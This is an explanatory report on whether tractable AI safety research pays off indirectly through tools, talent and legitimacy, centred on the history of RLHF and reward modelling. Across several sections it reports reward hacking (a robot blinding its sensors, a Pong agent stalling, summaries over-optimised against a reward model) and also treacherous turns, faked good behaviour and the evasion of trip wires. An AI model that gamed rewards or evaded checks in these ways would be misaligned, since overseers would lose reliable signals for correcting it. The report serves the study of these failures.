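# Tools, talent and legitimacy as returns on tractable AI safety research

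## What is tractable safety research, and why is it compared to searching under a streetlight?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend. With the systems of 2026, developers can mostly do this by trial and error, changing the training when somebody notices a model misbehaving. Many alignment researchers worry more about superintelligent systems, which don't exist yet and would be far better than any human at planning, research and persuasion. An aligned superintelligent system would keep acting on human intentions even when no human could follow its work or overrule it.

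Nobody can test that directly, because no such system exists and evidence from weaker ones may not carry over. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, describes the difficulty as a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to almost everything, its good behaviour doesn't extend with them, and the safety properties its developers had relied on break. The decisive experiment would be extremely dangerous, because it would involve giving the system enough power to do permanent damage and seeing whether it did. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* points out that people will at some point have to handle the problem or fail at it, unless they make sure that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents.

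Tractable safety research is safety work on problems that people can define, test and measure on existing AI systems. Researchers usually hope the results will matter for later systems too, but they don't need to establish whether they will before starting.

### Two problems from 2016

The best-known early list of such problems dates from June 2016. Public discussion of AI risk at the time was mostly about superintelligence, and plenty of AI researchers wanted nothing to do with it; Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled how often speakers at that summer's White House symposia on AI insisted on discussing short-term issues only. A group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried another way in. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out to highlight a few safety problems "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems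 of the time. Announcing the paper, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground the concerns in real machine learning research. (How machine learning researchers received the paper is a matter for later.)

The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by a badly chosen objective or a careless learning process. It lists five problems: side effects, reward hacking, overseeing a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, exploring safely, and coping with conditions that differ from training. The first two show what "tractable" means in practice.

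Side effects are one example. An engineer trains a robot by reinforcement learning, a method in which the robot tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. The robot earns its reward for moving a box across a room. A vase is in the way, and the robot knocks it over because going around would take longer and breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward. The engineer could add a penalty for broken vases, but no one can list everything else in the room that a robot might damage, such as electrical sockets and walls.

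Amodei and colleagues therefore discuss penalising change in general. The crudest version penalises the robot for the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the room, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. This gives the robot a reason to resist every change, including the ones that people in the room are making. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot followed some passive policy, such as standing still, so the robot isn't penalised for changes that would have happened anyway. But standing still isn't always passive, for example when a robot carrying something heavy suddenly stops what it is doing. The penalty also depends heavily on the choice of measure. A spinning fan is either constant or constantly changing, depending on how the engineer describes the state of the room.

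Researchers can investigate all of this without a superintelligence. The paper proposes a toy world with a block to move and many vases, rearranged at random each time so that the agent can't memorise a safe route. The experimenter doesn't tell the agent about the vases, but adds the penalty and sees whether the agent learns to go round them.

Reward hacking happens when a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by disabling its own vision. The problem arises because designers often have no direct access to what they care about, so they have to reward a measurement instead. The paper suggests building on the "delusion box", a simulated setting in which an agent can distort its own perceptions to appear successful. Researchers could build richer simulated worlds where such opportunities arise naturally, then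 look for training methods that produce agents that still pursue the goal in the outside world.

Either problem is appealing because a doctoral student can work on it, measure a result, and compare it with other people's results. A sceptic could start with the trip wire, one of the paper's proposed defences against reward hacking. A trip wire is a deliberate weakness that developers monitor so that they can stop any agent that exploits it. Amodei and colleagues concede that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire, leave it alone, and do something less obvious. Researchers can't learn how often that would happen by experimenting with a simple agent.

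### The keys in the park

The sceptics like to tell an old joke about a policeman who finds a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. After a while the policeman asks whether he dropped them here. The drunk says he dropped them in the park, but the light is better here.

The streetlight critique is that researchers choose problems because they are easy to study, not because they bear on aligning much more capable AI. Its fullest recent statement is *The Field of AI Alignment*, a "postmortem" that the alignment researcher John Wentworth published in December 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment work first appears. Wentworth (2024) claims that the large majority of AI safety researchers now choose problems this way, and offers two explanations for how that happened.

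One is selection. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each with a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence available to humans is misleading. She comes to understand why it is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge the answer. He produces some small results. Wentworth thinks they don't help with any problem that survival is likely to depend on, but because Bob has results, he stays and his funders keep paying him. Over a few hundred careers, the field fills with people like Bob, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest, because funders can tell whether a researcher is producing something more easily than whether it matters.

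Wentworth thinks ideas inside AI companies are selected in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI may hear one safety thinker say that racing is incompatible with safety and another leave a little room for it. The executive will adopt the more convenient view as company doctrine.

The other explanation is psychological. Carol, a third newcomer, notices that a capable system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In the extreme case, no one could detect the failure, so people would have nothing to correct and no signal to train on. She briefly wonders whether anyone could tackle the problem without relying on the sensors at all, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. Wentworth calls this flinching. People who flinch then justify it by saying that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that partial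 progress is still progress, or that today's work need only help with near-term AI, which can then solve the rest. He doesn't think these justifications are worth arguing with, because a person who has flinched will find another. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical depth of a physics postdoc, instead of the undergraduates who he says fill the field, and letting them form their own community.

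The selection story is plausible, and it would apply to any field where output is easier to see than value, but it can't establish that the output lacks value. Funders who reward visible results will produce a field full of them whether those results are useless or excellent. Wentworth grants that the easy problems might be the right ones under the selection model. He takes it as given that they are mostly the wrong ones and refers readers to earlier posts for the argument. The flinching story has a worse problem because it treats a researcher's reasons for choosing a tractable problem as symptoms of flinching, so no reason could count against it.

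Readers disagreed about the post, including in later reviews. One reviewer gave it a score of −4 and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of tractable problems. Another gave it +4 and praised its account of flinching, but doubted that a science does best when everyone works on one big problem.

The most useful version of the critique is in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, where Wentworth answers Leo Gao, another alignment researcher. Gao compares safety work to language research, where many experts once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real understanding. When GPT-2 appeared, he says, it was unclear whether a program that wrote passable stories was a first step towards general intelligence or a curiosity. Safety work might be just as hard to judge in advance. Wentworth replies that the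 test is whether the work is general enough to stay relevant after people have solved the rest of the problem and several things have changed in ways nobody can now predict. He thinks most work on present-day systems fails this test. He doesn't object to experiments as such, and he makes an exception for interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal computations. He considers it plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times longer than it seems to have.

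### Was the move to experiments a mistake?

Another reader in the same comments gave a more direct rebuttal, calling the theoretical work that Wentworth prefers "a castle in the clouds". In this commenter's account, early arguments about AI risk relied on loose analogies, especially with evolution, and on simplified pictures of AI, such as an agent with infinite computing power or one whose decision-making has a clean boundary with the outside world. The neural networks that later succeeded didn't fit these pictures, because they run on finite computing power and researchers can open them up and alter what they find. Even a correct theorem about idealised agents gave an engineer nothing to apply. The commenter thinks researchers turned to experiments because they had learned what kind of AI people were building, and that their real error was waiting so long. The commenter adds that theory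 is tempting too, because speculating about ideal agents is more fun than running experiments, especially for a newcomer.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that progress in aligning large neural networks will probably come from experiment. Progress in deep learning, the training of these networks, has come almost entirely that way, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions".

This is a good answer to the suggestion that researchers chose to search under the light only because it was bright, but a weaker one to the worry about superintelligence. Another participant in the thread asked whether the two sides meant the same thing by alignment, since preventing a less-than-human system from insulting its users is very different from ensuring that a system able to outwit everyone doesn't kill them. Experiments could be the right way to learn about real networks and still reveal little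 about one that can outwit its testers.

### Paying without solving

All of these defences claim that the research has direct value because work on today's systems bears, or might bear, on the hard problem. The 2016 paper took this position too, predicting that its five challenges would matter more as AI grew more capable. A different defence is that the research is worth doing even if the critic is right.

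An older LessWrong post, *Classification of AI alignment research*, ranked "good enough" alignment for non-superintelligent systems as the least useful kind of research. One commenter backed the ranking with the streetlight image and claimed that one unit of progress in the best direction is worth more than a thousand in a random useful one. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed with that claim but pointed out that research can do good without solving its problem. It can persuade people that there is a problem, and it can build a field by improving the field's reputation and adding people to it.

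The rest of this report focuses on this defence and mostly leaves out the argument over direct value. An indirect return is a benefit of research other than solving the problem it studies, and this report covers three. Tools are methods and software that researchers develop for one problem and that others can reuse. Talent is the supply of people who learn to do safety research by working on tractable problems. Legitimacy is acceptance by machine learning researchers outside the safety community that safety is a serious research subject.

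Two kinds of tool will come up often. The first is the reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Developers can then train a system against these predictions instead of asking a person every time. Amodei and colleagues proposed a similar method for cases where oversight is limited, in which a model learns to predict the reward and training uses its estimates wherever no one has supplied the real one. The second comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain or predict a network's behaviour from its internal computations.

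Tools, trained people and a better reputation count as returns on safety research only to the extent that the research had a counterfactual effect on them, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If AI companies would have built the same tool for commercial reasons in the same year, safety research deserves little credit for it. The same goes for a researcher who would have joined the field regardless.

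Indirect returns also depend on transfer, the degree to which a tool or skill gained on one problem works on a different and harder one. The 2016 paper set a similar standard for its own proposals: a penalty that saves the vases in a toy room should eventually work in totally new applications. The requirement is at least as demanding for indirect returns, because the critic's hard problem may differ from the toy one in ways nobody has yet described. Shah recognized this difficulty when he made the argument, and added that the side benefits still depend a good deal on aiming at the right problem, since a field can grow large and respectable and then solve the wrong one.

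## How could tools, talent and legitimacy justify the research?

People have mostly argued for these returns one at a time, while defending a particular line of research that they also hoped would help directly. Their arguments are worth separating from that hope, because the case for an indirect return can depend on the research helping directly.

### Build the simple version first

The fullest case for tools comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021. Much of his work there was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training a system to score well on a reward model. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends the work without claiming that RLHF solves alignment. He expected trouble from the beginning, because people are bad at judging the consequences of what a system does, and because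 a system might behave well in training and later turn on its developers too fast for them to respond, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. But before 2017, he says, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took no interest in what would go wrong if it worked.

Christiano thinks researchers have to build the basic solution before they can work productively on harder problems. They can argue about how RLHF will eventually fail, but they learn more by building the system and studying it, and he thinks safety researchers take some weak arguments too seriously. Building it also helps them decide what to work on next. Much of the older alignment research is necessary only if RLHF needs an impossible number of human judgements, which researchers can find out by trying it.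 And warning other people that RLHF wouldn't fix some speculative problem won't persuade them if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem, especially while existing systems have plenty of ordinary faults.

He also argues that later methods, such as debate and recursive reward modelling, need the same parts. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants trained on human feedback help people evaluate a more capable system. Both methods involve learning a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive, so anyone who has RLHF working already has some of what these methods need.

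Christiano's broadest claim is that this research builds practical expertise. He reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) often dismisses plans as "too complicated to work in practice", including some that are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters. Christiano thinks people can build complicated things in small steps, and that most difficulties shrink with testing. Someone who has learned to work this way by doing it could apply the skill to a method that looks nothing like RLHF. Christiano thinks the alternative is an alignment community that avoids every problem whose solution would make AI more useful, possibly avoids engineering altogether, and has no practice when it finally needs to implement something.

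The claim about shared parts is easy to check, but it only helps if the eventual solution resembles RLHF. The claim about expertise would still hold if the method changed much more, but it is vaguer, and it would be hard to say in advance what observation would count against it.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had made a related case in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). A narrowly superhuman model is one that could beat some group of people at a particular task. Her example is OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, which was trained on a vast amount of text about illness and could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra wants to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice and tell whether they had got it.

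She proposes practising on a small version of this problem, which she calls sandwiching. Researchers first train a model with help from experts, for example by having software engineers teach it to write short functions. Then they try to reach the same performance using only people who can't code. These people might use other models to explain technical terms, or split the task into pieces they can each judge. The researchers can tell how well this works by comparing the result with the expert-trained model.

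Researchers have to settle many unglamorous questions, such as which judges to choose, how to train them, what exactly to ask them, and how to combine answers that disagree. Cotra expects these details to affect whether alignment by human feedback succeeds. She thinks people who work on them now will build up infrastructure, good practice and know-how.

She then considers the objection that none of this addresses a treacherous turn. She concedes that it may not, but answers that this mostly weakens the hope of discovering a long-term solution, and that the know-how would matter anyway. Her answer is close to a pure form of the indirect defence. It still depends on alignment eventually involving learning from human feedback, which Cotra considers likely but a critic such as Wentworth need not accept.

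### Learning on the job

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety in 2017, expected most of the value of its grants in the area at the time to come from increasing the number of people with deep knowledge of both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. He used this to compare kinds of research in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). The MIRI programme he was reviewing aimed at a complete and principled account of how an agent should reason and make decisions. Dewey gave it about a 10% chance of significantly helping researchers to build aligned systems if it reached maturity. He also thought it was a poor way to grow the field, because few AI researchers supported it.

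Cotra describes more concretely how a field might grow. Aligning existing models takes software engineering, dealing with human contractors, and common sense, so several people can work under one lead researcher with good judgement. She guesses that a strong software engineer could start contributing after 6 to 12 months of retraining. The work could also grow with the industry, perhaps making up a constant 1% or 5% of all machine learning activity. She also thinks growth itself helps a nearly empty field, where newcomers have no mentors, experienced people have nobody to hire, and results have no ready audience.

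A research area can attract many researchers without teaching them much. In 2020, AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas separately for educational value and for helpfulness to existential safety, which is the prevention of AI catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. Educational value is how much more effective a researcher who already cares about existential safety might become by studying an area or contributing to it.

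Critch calls his scores "entirely subjective". He gives preference learning, which includes reward models, 1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 4 out of 10 for educational value. He gives the same scores to research on robustness to conditions that differ from training. He expects companies to use progress in robustness mostly to deploy products sooner. Studying robustness still helps him think about how a society copes when its circumstances keep changing, though he doubts that most researchers in the area see it that way.

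These scores partly support the talent argument. They imply that people can learn something from an area whose results hardly help, but not that tractable areas teach the most. Critch gives his highest educational score, 8 out of 10, to agent foundations, the theoretical field that includes the MIRI work Dewey thought was so poor for recruiting. A funder who wants many researchers and one who wants a few with unusual depth could fund different areas based on the same list.

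### Prestige instead of philosophy

The plainest argument for legitimacy comes from the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, in a comment on a paper he co-wrote, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Hendrycks wants more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety. He doesn't believe that research exclusively about artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as people across most tasks) could ever grow that large, because most academics won't consider it. So he would rather win researchers over with interesting problems than with alignment philosophy, and he wants work on safer systems to earn them prestige. The paper leaves out the term "AGI" and only hints at existential risk, to avoid putting readers off. Hendrycks also tells the alignment community to stop sneering at people who work on near-term problems, and to welcome excellent researchers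 who don't post on its forums or share its philosophy.

Hendrycks expects a larger community to make safety methods cheaper and companies more willing to adopt them. He also thinks safe systems will need many small improvements, more than a handful of researchers with the purest intentions could produce. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* adds that regulators could set higher and less intrusive standards if researchers had ready-made solutions to offer. Hendrycks also argues in his comment that researchers who aren't used to dealing with existing risks will be harder to interest in unfamiliar ones.

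Critch makes a similar argument about a different kind of legitimacy, that of demands on AI companies. Governments, employees and the public may demand, for example, that the companies' systems be fair or not lead to human extinction. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as technically impossible if the necessary methods are ten years of research away rather than one. Computer scientists can therefore make a future demand reasonable by working on solutions in advance. Critch considers this the most important thing they can do for existential safety, provided they don't exaggerate how complete the solutions are.

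Dewey gives a lot of weight to AI researchers' opinions in his comments on MIRI, but he doesn't make the legitimacy case, because he doesn't recommend any research on the ground that it would make safety respectable. He treats researchers' interest as evidence of a project's quality and as something the project needs to attract people. Computer scientists had reviewed five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, mostly unfavourably, and he counted this against the programme.

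He also gives a counterexample to his own method, which suggests that approval is an uncertain guide to which work is good. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up.

Another difficulty with Hendrycks's strategy is that someone who takes up robustness because the problem is interesting may never come to share the worry that motivated the paper, since the paper deliberately avoids pressing it. Machine learning researchers could come to respect safety research without caring any more about superintelligence.

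### Five tests

A return should pass five tests before anyone counts it in the research's favour:

1. It exists. Somebody built a tool that works, trained people who can do research, or changed what machine learning researchers regard as a serious subject.
2. Safety work uses it. A tool that only product teams run, or a researcher who leaves for an unrelated job, is not a return on safety research.
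3. It would not have arisen anyway. If it would have arisen later, the return is the time gained.
4. It transfers to harder problems than the one that produced it.
5. It outweighs its costs, which include any speeding up of dangerous AI and whatever the same people would otherwise have done.

Proponents of the argument concede most on whether the returns would have arisen anyway. Cotra expects that others would eventually have developed most of the know-how she describes. She guesses that without Christiano, who led an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, a human feedback paper of similar scale and quality might have taken another year or so. Christiano says that somebody was bound to do RLHF sooner or later. The research therefore usually makes a tool arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. Cotra points out that this is worth more if advanced AI is close, because there is less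 time for others to develop the tool anyway.

It may also matter who has the know-how. Cotra contrasts an alignment researcher with an engineer at Facebook who uses human feedback to improve the newsfeed. Both might develop the same technique in the same year, but the alignment researcher is more likely to keep looking for ways to make the work resemble the long-run problem, and will get advice from theorists while doing so. If that is right, developing a tool that would have arisen anyway can still give the people who most need it expertise they would otherwise lack.

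A defender who estimates when a tool would have arrived without the research has to use the same date when counting the research's benefits and its harms. Christiano answers the charge that safety researchers sped up commercial AI by arguing that RLHF was inevitable, but a commenter objected that people working on RLHF had earlier described their work as making a real difference. If the research brought RLHF forward by a year, a defender can credit it with providing the tool a year earlier but must also count any harm from that earlier arrival.

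Recruiting people can also conflict with making a difference, because the interest that makes a tractable problem good for growing the field also makes it more likely that somebody else would have worked on it. Critch scored the neglect of preference learning at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 1 out of 10 for 2020, and predicted 0 for 2030. The same trade-off led Dewey to favour funding some of MIRI's theoretical work, despite his low opinion of its chances. He thought other funders and AI researchers were especially likely to neglect it, so his support would make more of a difference if it proved useful.

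### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a funder reports that a programme of tractable research has trained 100 people. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Eighty of them stay in safety. Sixty of those 80 would have entered the field anyway, so the programme added 20. Only half of what the 20 learned is any use on harder problems, which leaves the equivalent of 10 fully prepared researchers:

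100 × (80/100) × (20/80) × (1/2) = 10

Because the factors multiply, the return is zero if any of them is zero, however many people the programme trained. It also depends heavily on how many people would have come anyway, which is the hardest number to find out. If 70 of the 80 would have come anyway instead of 60, the programme produced the equivalent of 5 researchers. If only 40 would have, it produced the equivalent of 20, but the funder would report the same 100 people in every case.

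The calculation may slightly undercount the programme's effect on the 60, who might have started sooner because of it. If the programme brought them in one year early, and each of the other 20 spends ten years in safety, the 20 contribute 20 × 10 × ½ = 100 useful person-years and the 60 contribute 60 × 1 × ½ = 30, for a total of 130.

Training newcomers also takes experienced researchers' time. If each of the 100 people needed a fifth of a year of it, the programme used 20 years. The benefit far exceeds this if a mentor's year is worth the same as a newcomer's. If a mentor's year is worth five times as much, the programme used the equivalent of 100 newcomer years, and the benefit is only slightly larger. If, in addition, 70 of the people would have come anyway instead of 60, the benefit falls to 85 and the programme does more harm than good.

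Other large totals overstate the benefit to safety research in the same way. For example, many people who download a tool will use it for other work, and many of the safety researchers who download it would have managed with a different one.

### Why not pay for the byproducts directly?

Someone who wants trained researchers could run a course, and someone who wants better software could hire engineers. Funding research on a problem that doesn't matter and hoping for side effects probably isn't the cheapest way to get either.

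The research is partly justified because people can't get some of these byproducts without it. Nobody learns from a course how to rescue an experiment that fails for unknown reasons, and Christiano's point about expertise concerns getting from an idea to something that works. Machine learning researchers give prestige to results they find impressive, so a campaign to raise the status of safety also needs some results. This is an argument for doing real research, but not for choosing a problem because of its byproducts, since a more important problem might have a tractable part that teaches the same skills.

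Cotra and Dewey both make the indirect argument, but they use byproducts only to choose between projects that already have other merits. Cotra calls the boost to careers and influence a real consideration that "can tip the scales", but wouldn't support the work purely for that purpose. Dewey says that to be effective for building the field, a research direction should be among the most promising anyone can think of, and he explicitly rules out using his argument to fund attractive work that isn't promising.

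They seem right about this, because researchers learn what a good problem looks like from the problems they work on. Cotra notes that mainstream researchers study interpretability and robustness for many reasons, so the priorities of those fields aren't designed to reduce long-run risk. Newcomers who care about that risk can struggle to find the relevant problems there, or a mentor who can identify them. A programme that picks its problems for their appeal will teach its students to do the same and produce more of the researchers that Wentworth complains about.

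### What would count against the argument?

The indirect defence can become as hard to refute as Wentworth's theory of flinching. If no safety researcher uses the tools, a defender can point to the people who learned by building them. If those people leave, the defender can say that the field's reputation improved. To avoid this, defenders would have to say beforehand which return they expect, who will use it, and roughly when.

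Christiano accepts that most of the benefits he lists "aren't real" if training on human evaluations can't work as an approach to alignment, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that it can't. He says almost all the arguments against it apply only to systems above human level, and it isn't clear how far above. He considers it a completely open empirical question whether systems would learn to fake good behaviour despite simple countermeasures. He thinks the existing arguments might justify a 50% probability that they would, but not 90%. He also thinks critics haven't shown that nobody could fundamentally improve RLHF.

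Christiano's concession makes the defence refutable but also narrower. In his version, the research keeps its value if RLHF fails on the hardest problems, since researchers will still have needed it to build something better, but it loses most of that value if nothing in the same family could work. Some engineering skill and a larger field might remain even then, but a defender who relies on these needs evidence that the skill would transfer to a very different kind of method and that researchers would be willing to change direction.

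Christiano also sets a condition that a project can't meet through byproducts alone, however many people it trains. He rejects the assumption that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and wants researchers to justify their work by arguing that it "actually helps address important failures". His examples include preventing rare but disastrous failures in situations that developers can't reproduce in training, and getting correct answers where human overseers can't easily judge them. He would also like researchers to fix cases in which a model seems to know something that it doesn't report, and to create small, contained versions of the treacherous turn to study. Researchers can begin all of this on existing models, so much tractable research could meet the condition.

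## Did reward modelling become a method that later safety work could use?

RLHF is the most favourable case for the tools argument. Researchers who were worried about much more capable AI developed it on video games and simulated robots, and Christiano has named later alignment methods that he says build directly on it. Whether a method does build directly on RLHF depends on which part it needs. Some need a working reward model, while others need only the idea that a system can learn from people's preferences.

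### Comparisons, a reward model and a penalty

RLHF starts with a person comparing two outputs from a system, such as two answers to one question, and picking the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. The method also needed a reward model, because reinforcement learning could take thousands of hours of practice, too many for people to watch and grade.

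The reward model is a neural network that takes in an output and returns a single number, its score. Researchers fit it to the comparisons by treating the scores as predictions of what people will choose. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two outputs, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.2) is about 1.22, the prediction is 3.32/4.54, or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same result. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings likewise predicts how often one beats the other.

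Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log P(the output the person chose)

If the person in the example chose A, the loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is about 1.31, and training shifts the scores by more. People make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. This lowers the prediction in the example to about 71% and caps all predictions at 95%.

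The last step is reinforcement learning, with the reward model standing in for the person. When researchers train a language model this way, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave the full reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* as

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

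Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives that response, π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Training aims to maximise the average *R*.

Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.1 and training has made answer A, an ordinary answer with a score of 1.2, four times as likely as it was at the start. The penalty is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which leaves a reward of 1.06. For a strange answer with a score of 1.5 that has become a thousand times as likely, the penalty is 0.69, which leaves 0.81. Answer A therefore has the higher reward, despite its lower score.

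Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the model from giving the same kind of response every time. It also keeps responses close to those on which they had trained the reward model, because scores for very unfamiliar responses may mean little. Researchers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the improved model's outputs and refitting the reward model.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

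Earlier groups had already used learning from comparisons on much simpler tasks. In their 2017 project, Christiano and colleagues set out to make it work with large neural networks. In the main experiments, contractors read a short description of a task and compared clips of one or two seconds. Without access to the task's real reward, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks after 700 comparisons.

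The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The system beat the standard method on the driving game Enduro because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. It never learned to pass the first level of Qbert, possibly because the short clips were confusing.

The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. For an Atari game, they estimated the cost at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. With costs this low, the old objection that human judgements were too expensive to train on no longer held.

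Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he considered using simulated feedback for the first project, until Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. He then hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. In amplification, people use AI systems to help with tasks too hard for them to do alone. Both projects took about 2.5 times as long as he had hoped.

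One reason was that an early language prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, wanted to start with RLHF and go beyond it using debate. He started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language project in 2019 after a lot of work on infrastructure.

The 2019 project also had trouble with its raters, who liked summaries copied from the original text and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them feedback on their work. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. OpenAI used much the same arrangement for its next system. Cotra expected such projects to produce this kind of practical know-how, and in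 this case one team passed it on to another.

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train models. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries 61% of the time over those by the posts' writers. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explains some of the gain, but after adjusting for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time. This version also summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained specifically to do so.

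OpenAI then applied the method to its paying customers' requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting system, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the researchers used to train GPT-3 by imitation. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons for the reward model. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels.

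Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. In tasks that called for using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

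It also made the model worse at some standard language tests, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. They reduced this effect by adding a term to the objective, γ E[log π(*x*)], which rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text *x* from its original training data, with γ setting the term's weight. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on the tests they used, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when explicitly asked to.

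ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was also trained with RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as systems for which RLHF was a key part of training.

So the tool exists, although people may credit it with too much. Christiano wrote in 2023 that imitation worked nearly as well for commercial purposes, and that people overestimate how much RLHF changes models' behaviour. The InstructGPT results suggest a somewhat larger effect. Contractors preferred the final model to one trained only by imitation about 73% of the time, and those who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. That is a substantial improvement over one imitation-trained model, but it doesn't show how well imitation would have worked with better example conversations.

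### Which safety methods needed the reward model?

Recursive reward modelling has the strongest claim to be a descendant of reward modelling, because it trains reward models repeatedly. Ouyang and colleagues give an early example of work in this direction, an OpenAI project on summarising whole books. People can't easily judge a summary of a book they haven't read, so the project had a model summarise short passages and then summarise the summaries, with people judging one step at a time. RLHF was a central part of the method.

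Debate needs only a judge whose decision provides the reward. If the judge is a person, training on many debates would be too expensive without a model that predicts the person's decisions, which is a reward model. If the judge is another AI system, researchers may not need to train a reward model. Christiano's claim that debate builds directly on RLHF is therefore right about debate with human judges, but less clearly right about other versions.

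With AI feedback, a model rather than a person compares responses. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) credits it with pioneering the use of explicit written principles to guide such feedback. A model uses the principles to criticise responses and choose between them, and its choices become training data. Anthropic kept the reward model and the reinforcement learning but replaced many of the human comparisons. This is a clear case of later safety work reusing reward modelling, since the same machinery worked with a new source of judgements.

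Reward models have also been useful to safety researchers because they go wrong. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues illustrated reward hacking with an imaginary cleaning robot, and a year later Christiano and colleagues reported a real case. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

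Stiennon and colleagues studied the problem more systematically by training a series of models with different values of β, so that some were optimised much more strongly for the reward model's score than others. They then had people rate the results. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, people liked them less even as the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. Part of the problem was that their reward models overvalued length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the shorter version higher only 63% of the time, whereas other people preferred it 76% of the time.

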